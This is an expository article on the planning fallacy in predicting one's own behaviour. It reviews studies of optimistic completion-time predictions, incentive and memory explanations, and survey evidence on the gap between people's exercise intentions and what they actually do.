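# The planning fallacy in predicting one's own behaviour

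## Plans, intentions, predictions and behaviour

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task or plan will go better than similar past ones did, despite knowing how those went. The term comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report they published as a paper in 1979. Their examples include writers who miss deadlines and engineers who underestimate how long repairs will take. Researchers have since found similar optimism in what people say about their everyday behaviour, such as how often they will exercise, how much they will save and whether they will give blood. Anyone who uses such statements to forecast attendance, sales or turnout needs to know how far the statements exceed actual behaviour.

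In everyday speech, people do not clearly distinguish wishes, intentions, plans and predictions. Suppose that on a Sunday evening a woman would like to go to the gym five times in the coming week. She intends to go four times, and has put four sessions in her calendar. When a friend asks how often she will really go, she says three. By the following Sunday, the gym's entry system has recorded two visits.

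Her *goal* is five visits, the number she would like to make whether or not she expects to. Her *intention*, a present commitment to do something, is four. Her *self-prediction*, an estimate of what she will in fact do, is three, though she could also have given a probability or a date. Her *behaviour* is two visits. She falls three visits short of her goal, two short of her intention and one short of her prediction. The shortfall of two is her *intention-behaviour gap*. She predicted half of it, since she already expected to skip one session that she intended to attend. The other half, the visit she predicted and did not make, is her only error of prediction. The difference between her goal and her intention is not an error, because people want many things they never commit to. An analyst who counted the four sessions in her calendar as visits would have a *plan-based estimate*, a figure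 for behaviour that rests on a plan, intention or prediction instead of a record, and it would be double the true number.

Psychologists have distinguished intentions from predictions since the 1980s, though not always in their questionnaires. *Discrepancies in Exercise Intention and Expectation* (Rhodes and Matheson, 2005) uses definitions from Warshaw and Davis, who define an intention as the degree to which a person has formed conscious plans to act, and an expectation (their word for a self-prediction) as the person's estimate of how likely they are to act. The two should draw on different considerations. According to *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a meta-analysis, people who predict their own behaviour consider how feasible it is as well as how desirable, while intentions depend more on desirability.

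In practice, people's stated intentions and expectations can be hard to tell apart. Rhodes and Matheson asked 241 students how far they agreed that they "plan" and "intend" to exercise regularly over the next two weeks, and then how far they "expect" and are "likely" to. The two pairs of answers correlated at 0.93. A quarter of the students expected less than they intended, 69% gave equal answers and 6% expected more. Expectations fell below intentions mainly among students who felt little control over their exercise or little commitment to their plans. The questions' near-identical wording and seven-point scales probably made the answers more similar, and asking for a number of exercise sessions might well reveal a larger difference.

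Older research often mixes questions about intention with questions about expectation. The US National Cancer Institute's guide to these measures cites a meta-analysis of 154 studies, of which only 20 used pure intention questions, 40 used expectation questions and 88 used a combination. A published "intention" may therefore already include some of the person's own allowance for things going wrong. Agreement scores also have no natural unit. An answer of six out of seven doesn't correspond to any number of visits, so it can't be compared directly with a record of visits. In *Beyond the cross‐section*, Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) say that the intention and the behaviour should match in target, action, context and time. For example, answers to "Do you intend to attend the fitness course this Friday?" should be compared with attendance on that Friday. Comparing an intention to exercise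 regularly over six months with last week's minutes of activity produces a gap that is partly an artefact of the questions.

### The 1979 account

Kahneman and Tversky distinguish two kinds of information that a forecaster can use, for example to predict the sales of a new novel. Singular information is about the case itself, here the novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, here the sales of other novels. They claim that people rely on singular information even when it is scant and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional information. They gave planning as one of several examples.

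Kahneman and Tversky distinguished an "internal approach", in which the planner considers only the parts of the plan, from an "external approach", in which the planner treats it as one of a class of similar plans. Later writers call these the *inside view* and the *outside view*, and call the class of similar past cases the *reference class*. On the inside view, the woman sees three free evenings in her week and a bag by the door, and predicts three. On the outside view, she looks up her last eight weeks, finds an average of two, and predicts two without considering what might go wrong on a particular day.

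One explanation for why the inside view makes people too optimistic, rather than inaccurate in both directions, is that small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, so the planner leaves it out, but the chance that at least one occurs can be large. With ten independent disturbances at 5% each, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Planners who know this often add a margin for slippage, but Kahneman and Tversky thought the margin was rarely adequate because people adjust too little from their original figure. The outside view avoids this problem because past completion times already include delays from strikes and weather, whether or not anybody could have listed them beforehand.

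They also suggested that the inside view is strongest when a case seems unique, as it does to people who know it in detail or are closely involved in it. The form of the question also matters. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop breaks the total into components, but the same expert, asked by what percentage the project will exceed its budget, is more likely to think of how far other projects exceeded theirs.

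This was fairly slight evidence about planning. Kahneman and Tversky cited one study of engineers' estimates for power-station repairs and the familiar habits of scientists and writers, and otherwise relied on experiments about other kinds of judgement. They accepted that wishful thinking sometimes plays a part, but thought it could not be the whole cause, because the underestimates frequently persist even when people are penalised for them. It is also not always obvious which past cases count as similar. The woman could use her own last eight weeks, every January since she joined, or all members of her age, and each may give a different answer. A narrower group of cases resembles hers more closely but contains fewer outcomes.

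### Why knowledge of the past matters

Roger Buehler, a psychologist who has studied the planning fallacy since the early 1990s, described it to the podcast Freakonomics as underestimating how long a project will take "while knowing that similar projects have typically taken longer in the past". A wrong prediction made without that knowledge is still an error, but it is easy to explain. For example, a new gym member who has never used a gym may predict three visits a week and make two because she lacks information, and a couple of months of attendance might correct her predictions. A member who wrongly remembers going three times a week is reasoning sensibly from a bad memory. Under the strict definition, a member commits the planning fallacy only if she can correctly report an average of two visits a week and still predicts three for next week, though nothing has changed.

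*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) suggests that many people intend to finish their work on time even though they know they have often failed to do so before. It describes academics who take home a full briefcase every Friday, meaning to finish everything in it, though they are well aware that they have never got past the first job or two. In a classroom survey, students reported having finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they had expected. Their reports were not checked against records, but they are enough to show that the students were aware of having often finished later than expected.

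Much of the research on optimistic predictions does not establish the planning fallacy proper. A study that collects a prediction and an outcome can show that people were too hopeful, but to show the planning fallacy it must also establish what they believed about their earlier attempts. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) therefore calls the basic tendency "underestimation bias" or "optimistic bias" and treats the planning fallacy as one form of it. The remedy may also differ. Giving people the facts about their past attempts can help those who lack them, but people who have the facts and set them aside need a reason to apply them to the current case. A prediction that is more optimistic than a person's record can still be right, for example if someone who expects to go to the gym more often has moved to a flat across the road from it.

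### Being late and not acting

The error takes two forms. People underestimate how long a task will take, and they overestimate how likely they are to act or how often they will.

Wiese and colleagues distinguish *performance time*, the hours a person spends working on a task, from *completion time*, the point at which the task is finished. A tax return may need three hours of work but take three weeks to finish. People are optimistic mainly about completion times, which also depend on interruptions, competing demands and procrastination. The best-known demonstration of the planning fallacy, Buehler and colleagues' study of students' theses, concerns completion times.

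For the second form, Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, list findings that people overestimate how likely they are to vote, donate blood, give generously to charity and behave healthily, and that they expect to save more than they do. The 1979 text was about durations and costs, so applying it here is an extension, and it fits less well than it first appears to. A thesis has many steps that its author can forget to count, whereas a gym visit has very few. But each gym visit requires a fresh decision, and that decision is open to present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate drawbacks and rewards. Late work also tends to get finished eventually, but a gym session missed on a given day can't be completed late.

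Some questions involve both forms. Someone who gives a 90% chance of painting the living room within 30 days can turn out wrong because the painting took too long or because they never started. Knowing only whether the room was painted in time is not enough to tell which happened.

### Measuring the error

*Mean bias* is the average of prediction minus outcome. The woman at the gym predicted three visits and made two, so her bias is +1 and her *ratio of actual to predicted* is 2/3, or 0.67. For durations, optimism produces a negative bias and a ratio above 1. A job that someone expects to take ten days and that takes fifteen has a bias of −5 days and a ratio of 1.5. For a group, the ratio should be calculated from the totals. If one person predicts one visit and makes two, and another predicts ten and makes five, the totals give 7/11, or 0.64, which is optimistic. Averaging their individual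 ratios, 2 and 0.5, gives 1.25, which makes the same pair look pessimistic.

The natural test of predictions given as probabilities is *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and actual rates. Of the things given a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Similarly, when a forecaster is 98% sure that a quantity lies between two values, the true value should fall outside them about 2% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky cite a 1977 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in which it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters who gave ranges for the next day's temperature were an exception. They missed about as often as their stated confidence implied, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to constant repetition and prompt feedback.

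*Discrimination* is how well predictions separate people who will act from those who will not, or people who will do much from those who will do little. The correlation between predictions and outcomes measures it. A more intuitive measure is the share *p* of pairs of people in which the one who predicted more also did more. The index 2*p* − 1 is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect ordering, so predictions that order 80% of pairs correctly score 0.6.

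Suppose that ten people each say there is an 80% chance that they will go to the gym on Saturday, and five go. The mean bias is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5/0.8, or 0.63. Calibration looks poor, although the sample is small. If each person really had an independent 80% chance of going, five or fewer would go about one time in thirty. The predictions show no discrimination, because everybody gave the same answer. Lowering all ten predictions to 50% would remove the bias and give the right number of visitors, but it would not help identify which five would go.

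A prediction error is different from an intention-behaviour gap. One common measure of the gap, which Jekauc and colleagues set out, is the number of people who intended to act and did not, divided by the number who intended to act. Suppose ten people all intend to do something on Saturday, each predicts an 80% chance of doing it, and five do it. The gap is 5/10, or 50%. If each had predicted a 50% chance, their predictions would have been unbiased, but the gap would still have been 50%.

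A group's predictions can also be right on average but inaccurate for individual members. The lists below show predicted and actual visits over a month for two invented groups of four gym members, with each member's figures in the same position in both of their group's lists.

| | Predicted | Actual | Mean bias | Actual ÷ predicted | Average miss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6, 8, 10, 12 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | +4 | 0.56 | 4 | 1.0 |
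| Group B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6, 8, 2, 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 4 | −0.6 |

The average miss, which ignores whether a prediction was too high or too low, is four visits in both groups. Group A's predictions are far too high but very useful, since subtracting four from each gives every member's exact figure. Group B's add up to the right total, which is all a manager ordering towels needs, but they are worse for predicting individuals than writing down five visits for everyone, which would halve the average miss. The thesis study showed a milder version of group B's pattern. Asking students to assume the worst cut the mean bias from 21.6 days to 6.9 but left the average miss at about 23.

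Predicting which people will act more often is also different from predicting in which weeks one person will act. Jekauc and colleagues warn against inferring the second from the first, since members with stronger intentions may go more often overall while a member's intention in a given week is a poor guide to whether they go that week. In one study they cite, about half of the variance in intentions to be physically active, and over three quarters of the variance in daily activity, was within individuals rather than between them. A survey that correctly ranks members by keenness could therefore help little in predicting who will come this Thursday.

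## Student theses and other work with a deadline

Buehler and colleagues ran five studies for their 1994 paper, the first on honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of the thesis course and asked when each would hand in the thesis. They also asked for a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and another if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived, so the outcomes did not depend on anyone's memory.

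The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days from the phone call. Their best case averaged 27.4 days and their worst case 48.6 days. They actually took 55.5 days, which is 1.6 times their best guess and a week longer than their worst case. Only 11 of the 37 (30%) finished by the date they had predicted. Four finished by their best-case date and 18, just under half, by their worst-case date. Another four had still not finished two semesters later. The averages leave these four out, so they understate the delay.

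Many students finished within five or ten days of their predicted date, hardly anyone finished early, and some finished very late, so the average delay of three weeks doesn't describe a typical student. The predictions were still informative, because students who predicted later dates generally finished later (a correlation of 0.77).

These results fit the inside view but don't test it directly. Most people write only one honours thesis, so the students had no earlier thesis of their own to ignore, and nobody asked what they knew about other students' theses. The worst-case answers are more informative, because a student who imagines everything going wrong presumably still starts from their own plan and adds time for the troubles they can think of, and about half of the students still didn't allow enough time.

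### Ordinary tasks over a week

A thesis is an unusually large piece of work, and these theses had no firm external deadline. Buehler and colleagues next asked 104 students to name two tasks they intended to finish in the coming week, one for their courses and one not. The tasks included essays, lab reports, cleaning a flat and fixing a bicycle. The students predicted when they would finish each task and rated, as a percentage, how certain they were of finishing by then. They came back a week later to report what they had done. At the end of the semester, the researchers telephoned those who had reported unfinished tasks.

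Almost half of the tasks were unfinished after the week, although the students had chosen tasks they meant to finish by then. By the end-of-semester call, 6 of the 97 school tasks and 16 of the 78 other tasks (about a fifth) were still not done. For the non-school tasks, a forecaster would therefore have needed to consider whether the student would do the task at all, as well as when.

The table compares these tasks with the theses and two later studies. The averages exclude unfinished tasks, but the shares finished on time count them as late.

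| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Actual ÷ predicted | Finished by predicted time | Average certainty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 | 30% | not asked | 0.77 |
| School task, coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 | 37% | 74% | 0.36 |
| Other task, coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 | 43% | 70% | 0.48 |
| School project, next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 | 44% | 84% | 0.81 |
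| Computer tutorial, no prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 | 29% | not asked | 0.60 |

The students were far too confident. They gave school tasks a 74% chance of being finished by the predicted time, but finished only half that proportion by then. Their certainty weakly predicted which tasks they would finish on time, with a correlation of 0.29 for school tasks and 0.23 for the others. In the later study of school projects, there was no reliable relationship.

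The certainty ratings are also evidence against the objection that the students were only reporting when they hoped to be done. Students who were only hoping would have had little reason to call their predictions 70% or 74% certain. They may instead have made optimistic predictions to look efficient. To test this, Buehler and colleagues told half of the students that the study was about the accuracy of predictions and that they would have to report their actual completion times. These students were just as optimistic as the rest. However, the students reported their own completion times, and nobody checked them.

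Deadlines were a much better guide to when students would finish than the students' own predictions. Sixty-two of the students had an external deadline for their school task, on average 12.9 days away. They predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. The deadlines correlated at 0.82 with their completion times but at only 0.23 with their predictions. Assuming that each student would finish on the due date would have been about two days too pessimistic on average, while the students' predictions were about five days too optimistic.

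Students probably had the knowledge to take this simple outside view. In the researchers' classroom survey, students said that they finished about three quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. They seem to have known how deadlines usually affected their work but not to have applied that knowledge to their current task.

### Thinking aloud

The weekly tasks showed that predictions were optimistic but not how people made them, so Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say every thought aloud while they described a school project, gave its deadline and predicted when they would finish it. The experimenter started a tape recorder and left the room. Assistants who did not know the hypotheses sorted the remarks of the 67 students whose recordings were audible.

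On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about plans for the project, such as which evening they would start and whose computer they would use. Another 15% were about the deadline, and only 3% were about possible future problems. Past projects that had gone to plan accounted for 6%, and ones that had run into trouble for 1%. The rest were about the student's own character or other people's experiences.

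Participants worked out a sequence of steps and based their predicted completion date on it. When they mentioned their past, they usually picked occasions that supported their optimism. This is the most direct evidence that people take the inside view when left to themselves.

The recordings can't show that the plans caused the optimism. Students who finished on time devoted 12% of their remarks to past experience and those who finished late devoted 5%, but so few students mentioned the past that this difference could easily be due to chance. People's remarks also don't reveal everything that influences them. The students' predictions followed their deadlines closely, with a correlation of 0.87, although most of their remarks were about other things. Past experience might also have affected their predictions without being mentioned much.

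The error in this study was also much smaller, about one day. This may be because these students wrote down the deadline before predicting, whereas the students with weekly tasks gave the deadline afterwards.

The same students then explained one occasion when they had finished a project later than expected, and one when a friend had. Most could remember one of their own, so they had not simply forgotten their failures. Raters judged the causes students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary than those they gave for a friend's (4.7 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and more specific to that project (4.2 against 3.6). The students also blamed outside circumstances slightly more for their own lateness.

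Such explanations would make it easy to set past failures aside. A student who blames last term's late essay on a broken laptop has no reason to expect this term's essay to be late, unlike one who thinks she always starts too late. However, the students chose which occasions to describe, and some may have picked cases where the cause really was exceptional.

### Reminding people of their record

If people simply fail to think of the past, reminding them of it should make their predictions more realistic. Buehler and colleagues tested this with 123 students who had to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Half had one week to do it and half had two. The researchers had secretly set the computer to log when each student finished.

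A control group made predictions without any prompting. A recall group first reported how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and were asked to keep those experiences in mind. A linking group answered the same questions about the past. Before predicting, they also worked out the date they would finish the tutorial if they finished as far ahead of the deadline as usual, and wrote a plausible story, based on their past experiences, of how they might finish on that date.

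| | Control | Recall | Linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average miss, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Remembering the past made almost no difference to the students' predictions. Those in the recall group had just written that they usually finish about a day before a deadline, but they still predicted that they would finish this assignment several days early. This is probably the paper's best demonstration of the planning fallacy in its strict sense, because the researchers knew what the students believed about their own record at the time of the prediction.

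The linking exercise removed the mean bias by making enough students too pessimistic to balance those who were still too optimistic, much as the worst-case question did for the theses. Predictions still missed by about two days on average, and the higher correlation in the linking group was not statistically reliable. The exercise had no detectable effect on when students finished.

It is less clear that the linking group took the outside view. Their predictions were unrelated to the completion times they had just reported as typical, and only one in eight mentioned past experience when listing their thoughts. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have persuaded students that something would probably delay them, even if they couldn't say what. They acknowledge that writing any pessimistic story might have had the same effect. No group wrote a story without reference to the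 past, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

Students who had predicted from their own records would usually have been too pessimistic about the tutorial. They reported typically finishing 1.3 days before a deadline, but on average they finished the tutorial nearly three days before a one-week deadline and nearly five days before a two-week deadline. Some optimism relative to the past was justified, but the control group expected even more improvement than there was. In a later summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Buehler describes students who say they usually finish close to deadlines, expect to finish the next project well ahead, and then finish right at the deadline as usual. The tutorial students fit the first two parts better than the last.

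### Predictions by other people

People who are not doing the work have no plan of their own to focus on. Buehler and colleagues asked another 123 students to predict when members of the control group would finish the tutorial. Each member had three of these observers, who all saw the deadline and the member's own prediction. One also saw the thoughts the member had written down while predicting, another saw the member's account of past completion times, and the third saw both.

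The students took 6.8 days on average. They had predicted 5.5 days, which was 1.3 too few, and the observers predicted 8.5, which was 1.7 too many. Counting errors in either direction, the observers were off by an average of 2.7 days and the students by 1.8, though that difference could be due to chance. The observers' pessimism makes sense if they relied on the students' records, because the students finished the tutorial further ahead of the deadline than they usually finished such work.

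When listing their thoughts, 48% of the observers mentioned the student's past experience, compared with 2% of the students. That fits the idea that doing the task draws people to the inside view. But observers who saw only the student's thoughts and plans predicted 8.0 days, while those who saw the past completion times predicted 8.7 or 8.8. Information about the past therefore accounts for less than a day of the three-day difference between the observers and the students.

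The observers also had a different task from the students. They had to decide whether to believe someone else's prediction, which gave them reason to look for what might go wrong. In each group of observers, between a third and three fifths mentioned possible future problems, compared with a tenth of the students. Evaluating a plan after somebody has made it may partly correct for the inside view, even without figures on past cases.

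### Incentives for speed

People may also predict an early finish because they want one, not just because of what they attend to. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) brings together several experiments on this question.

In one experiment, the psychologist Byram showed 66 people the instructions for folding an origami figure, asked how long they would take and then timed them. She paid about half of them a flat $3 and the others for speed, from $1 for beating the slowest quarter of a comparison group up to $4 for matching the fastest quarter. The people paid for speed predicted 6.7 minutes on average, and those on the flat fee predicted 10.1 minutes. Both groups took 9.8 minutes. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference in pay very likely caused the difference in predictions.

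Tax returns show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In a 1997 study by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald, people who expected a refund predicted filing their returns a median of 27.6 days before the deadline, but filed 15.2 days before. People who expected no refund predicted 16.9 days and filed 12.9 days before. Those expecting a refund therefore predicted filing nearly eleven days earlier than the others, but filed only about two days earlier. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than Byram's experiment, but the stakes were real and the task was familiar to most adults.

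Paying for accuracy should have the opposite effect, and *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, by Brunnermeier and colleagues, reports that it does, but the evidence is rather thin. The paper cites an anagram experiment in which students offered a bonus for accurate prediction expected to take 5.8 minutes and other students expected to take 4.1, while both groups took about 5.5. A 2005 review by the psychologists Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie describes the payments in the same experiment as rewards for speed and gives a smaller difference, with paid students 9% too optimistic and unpaid students 5% too pessimistic. It is therefore hard to say how much the accuracy bonus contributed.

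People may also want to impress whoever is asking. *The Social Implications of Planning* describes an experiment in which participants predicted how long a task would take, either anonymously or by telling an experimenter they had already met. Only the spoken predictions were too optimistic, and they were also less closely related to how long people took. This seems to conflict with the weekly-task study, in which telling students that their accuracy would be assessed had no effect. But the two manipulations are different, and a student who expects a check on accuracy may still want to sound capable in front of a person, and may sincerely believe the prediction too.

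None of this rules out the inside view. People who stand to gain from finishing quickly may imagine a smoother plan and base their prediction on it. Byram suggested that the people she paid for speed might have selectively imagined scenarios in which they finished fast and earned the most.

### Optimism as a benefit

Brunnermeier and colleagues ask whether some optimism might leave people better off. In their model, people dread work they expect to do later, so believing that a job will be easy makes the present more pleasant. The same belief leads them to postpone too much of the work. The belief that is best for their overall well-being balances the more pleasant present against the harm from postponing.

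The model has two periods, say two weeks. The unpleasantness of working *w* hours in a week is *w*²/2, so long weeks are disproportionately unpleasant and the best plan is to spread the work evenly. Suppose a report will take 12 hours, but the writer sees only 6 of them at the start and discovers the other 6 in the second week.

A realist expects all 12 hours and works 6 each week. Each week's work causes 18 units of unpleasantness (6²/2), and dreading the second week adds another 18 during the first, for a total of 54. An optimist thinks that the hidden part will take only 2 hours, so she expects 8 hours in all and plans to work 4 each week. Her first week causes 8 units from work and 8 from dread. In the second week she finds that she has 8 hours left, which cause 32 units and bring her total to 48. The optimist suffers 4 units more than the realist from the work itself, 40 instead of 36,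 but 10 units less from dreading it.

More generally, if each half of the job takes *h* hours, the best belief is that the hidden half will take (1 − δ)*h*/(3 + δ) hours, where δ is how much the memory of the first week's work still bothers the writer in the second week. In the example, the memory does not bother her at all, so δ is 0 and the best belief is 6/3, or 2 hours. If the memory is as unpleasant as the work was, δ is 1 and the best belief is 0 hours.

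In this model, pay for speed makes the optimistic belief more attractive, because people who expect to finish quickly also expect more money. Pay for accuracy makes the belief less attractive, because an overly optimistic prediction earns less. The model also implies that people gain little by expecting to finish early when they can't leave early, which may be why some laboratory tasks show no optimism. Brunnermeier and colleagues contrast these tasks with another of Byram's experiments, in which people assembled a computer stand and could go home when they finished. The participants predicted 48 minutes and took 76.

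The model can also explain why people set themselves deadlines. Before work begins, a person can be realistic enough to see that she will do too little in the first week, and so commit herself to a minimum. Ariely and Wertenbroch ran an experiment in 2002 in which people had three weeks to proofread three texts. Those who chose their own intermediate deadlines did better than those with only a final deadline, and those with evenly spaced deadlines did better still. A person who was wholly naive about her present bias would see no need for such a deadline, and one who understood it completely would predict her own behaviour correctly. Someone who was only partly naive, however, might both set a deadline and remain too optimistic, so the experiment does not single out the model. (Experiments with paid tedious tasks, covered later, measure naivete more directly.)

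Brunnermeier and colleagues tested their theory against other people's published experiments. Simpler accounts of wishful thinking would also predict that people paid to finish quickly expect to do so. The theory's distinctive claim is that this optimism makes people better off, but the experiments did not measure well-being. In the model, people also underestimate the amount of work, whereas the optimism Wiese and colleagues describe is mainly about when a task will be finished.

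### Misremembered durations

In their 2005 review, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argue instead that people do consult their memories of past tasks, but remember the tasks as taking less time than they did. An accountant who spent 90 minutes on last month's expenses may remember spending 60, and predict 60 for this month's. Her prediction would be too optimistic even though she drew on her experience, and reminding her of the past wouldn't help unless someone also corrected her memory of how long the task took.

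This account predicts that people will underestimate the time needed for familiar tasks more than for new ones, because only familiar tasks come with a misleading memory. The opposite would seem more likely if optimism came from neglecting experience, since people with no experience have nothing to temper their optimism. The review describes a study of pianists that supports the memory account. The pianists overestimated the playing time of a recently learned piece by 48% and of a well-learned piece by 11%, but underestimated that of an extremely well-learned piece by 19%.

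Experiments with origami rabbits support the same conclusion. Students who had never made the rabbits predicted a median of 20 minutes for folding three, but took 11. Other students, who estimated the time only after folding three, remembered taking 10 minutes but had taken 13.5. In a larger follow-up, students who had folded three rabbits underestimated how long three more would take. Their error was about as large as the error other students made in remembering how long the first three had taken.

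Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, compared people doing a task with people watching it. They attribute the errors to how much a person has to store in memory about the task, rather than to how involved the person is in doing it. This challenges the view that people are optimistic because they are absorbed in their own plans.

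Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told college students how long they had actually taken on an earlier task, such as counting paper or writing an essay, before asking them to predict a similar one. Their predictions became more accurate. Asking the tutorial students to recall their past had not improved their predictions, which suggests that true figures help where recollections do not. People may also find a researcher's measured time harder to dismiss than their own memory. If so, the feedback would work partly by getting them to stop neglecting the past, as the inside view would suggest.

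The strongest evidence that memory is not the whole explanation comes from the tutorial experiment. Students remembered finishing past assignments about a day before the deadline, yet the control group predicted finishing this one between three and seven days before. If their memories were wrong, finishing earlier than usual this time suggests that the memories were too pessimistic, and correcting them would have made the puzzle worse.

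Byram's results are also hard to explain by memory alone. Paying people for speed shortened their predictions by a third, though it can't have changed what they remembered about folding paper. The people who assembled the computer stand were presumably new to that job, so if faulty memory were the cause, they should have been less likely to underestimate how long it would take. They may, however, have had misleading memories of assembling other furniture.

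The two sides have mostly studied different errors. In the origami and paper-counting experiments, people did short tasks in one sitting, so they only had to predict working time. Buehler and colleagues asked for completion dates. In one study from the 2005 review, students on a programming course underestimated a project of about 11 hours by 18%, whereas the students with weekly tasks took 84% longer to finish them than they had predicted. The comparison is rough because the tasks and students differed, but it suggests that misjudged working time is only a small part of why ordinary tasks finish late. Memory could still matter when people predict how often they will do something, and one way to find out is to compare gym members' recollections with their entry records.

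## Exercise intentions in surveys

Health psychologists usually study exercise intentions with two questionnaires. People first rate how strongly they intend to exercise regularly over the coming weeks, and some weeks later they report how active they have been. Few of these surveys include a question about how often people expect to exercise, so they measure an intention-behaviour gap, and it is harder to tell whether people also mispredicted their behaviour.

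### Four groups

Researchers choose one cut-off for intention and another for activity. For example, they may count people as intenders if they agree that they intend to exercise regularly, and as active if they reach the public health guideline of 150 minutes of moderate to vigorous activity a week. This sorts people into four groups, according to whether they intended to be active and whether they were. Orbell and Sheeran used this method in 1998, as Prestwich (2015) recounts, and it has since become standard in exercise research.

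Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013) pooled ten such studies with 3,899 participants in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* Feil, Fritsch and Rhodes updated this work in 2023. The update, which is also a chapter of Feil's dissertation, *The role of anticipated affect and intention in physical activity behavior* (2025), covers 29,600 people in 25 samples, almost all of them Canadian or Dutch. In a more recent single study, *From Intention to Enactment*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 1,670 undergraduates at ten Chinese universities.

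| | Rhodes and de Bruijn | Feil and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, active | 42% | 38.7% | 43.2% |
| Intended, inactive | 36% | 33.0% | 23.8% |
| Did not intend, active | 2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not intend, inactive | 21% | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Share of intenders who were inactive (the gap) | 46% | 47.6% | 35.5% |
| Share of non-intenders who were active | 9% | 14% | 25% |

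(The shares in the two meta-analyses add up to slightly more than 100% because the researchers estimated each one separately.)

In both meta-analyses, nearly half of the people who intended to be active were not. Knowing someone's intention still helps a good deal in predicting what they will do. Feil and colleagues found that just over half of the intenders were active, compared with about one in seven of the non-intenders. Their description of success as "nearly at chance" understates how well intentions predict behaviour.

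Very few people exercise without intending to, so they barely offset the many who intend to exercise but don't. Rhodes and de Bruijn found that 78% of people intended to be active but only 44% were, so using the share of intenders to forecast the share who would be active would have given far too high a figure.

Some of the people classed as "unsuccessful intenders" had not failed to carry out an intention. In 11 of the 25 samples in the update, people answered the questions about intention and activity on the same occasion, so an "unsuccessful intender" was someone who had not been active recently but meant to be in future. In the other samples, between 2 and 26 weeks passed between the two measurements, which gave people time to change their minds. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites an analysis of seven physical activity studies in which intentions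 correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable, but at only 0.27 among people whose intentions shifted. Someone who decides not to exercise after all counts towards the gap in the same way as someone who still intends to exercise but doesn't.

### Where to draw the line

In the Chinese study, the size of the gap depended heavily on the cut-off for counting students as intenders. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, three statements about whether they intended, planned and were likely to exercise regularly over the next month, meaning at least three times a week for at least 20 minutes. About two weeks later, they chose the statement that best described their current exercise. Han and colleagues counted students as intenders if their ratings averaged at least 4, the first clearly positive answer, and found that 35.5% of these intenders were not exercising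 regularly. The gap would have been 39.9% with a cut-off just above 3.5 and 17.7% with a cut-off of 5.

The stricter cut-off gives a smaller gap because it selects students who are more committed. It probably also selects a higher proportion of students who were already exercising. Han and colleagues did not measure how active the students were at the start, and their "active" category includes people who had exercised regularly for more than six months. Many of the students who followed through may have been continuing a routine, which is easier than starting one.

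Intenders were more likely to be active later if they had decided when, where, how often and what kind of exercise they would do, if their intentions were stronger, or if exercise was more automatic for them. Plans for dealing with obstacles made no separate difference. The students who thought aloud about their projects had also planned in detail, but their predictions were still optimistic. A detailed plan may make someone both more likely to act and too confident that they will.

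### Self-reported activity

Participants reported their own activity in 23 of the 25 samples in the update, and the Chinese students did so by answering a single question. If people overstate how much they exercise, researchers will count some who didn't follow through on their intentions as having done so, and the gap will look too small. Suppose 100 people intend to exercise and 54 of them later say they did, but 9 of the 54 are wrong. The reported gap is 46%, while the true gap is 55%.

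Self-reports can also make intentions look like better predictors than they are, since people who have told a researcher that they intend to exercise may want their later answers to be consistent. Conner and Norman cite a meta-analysis in which intentions, together with people's sense of control over their exercise, explained 26% of the variance in self-reported activity but only 12% of the variance in objectively measured activity. Misreporting may not explain the whole difference. A motion sensor picks up a brisk walk to work and may miss an hour in the pool, so its readings can differ from an honest answer about exercise. The next section uses records of gym visits, which more closely match a question about gym visits.

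### What a correlation leaves out

Many studies avoid cut-offs by correlating the strength of people's intentions with how much they exercise. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies, with 109 samples and 47,548 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.41. The correlation varied widely between samples. It was 0.04 in one sample of Chinese adults and 0.77 in one of young teenagers in Singapore.

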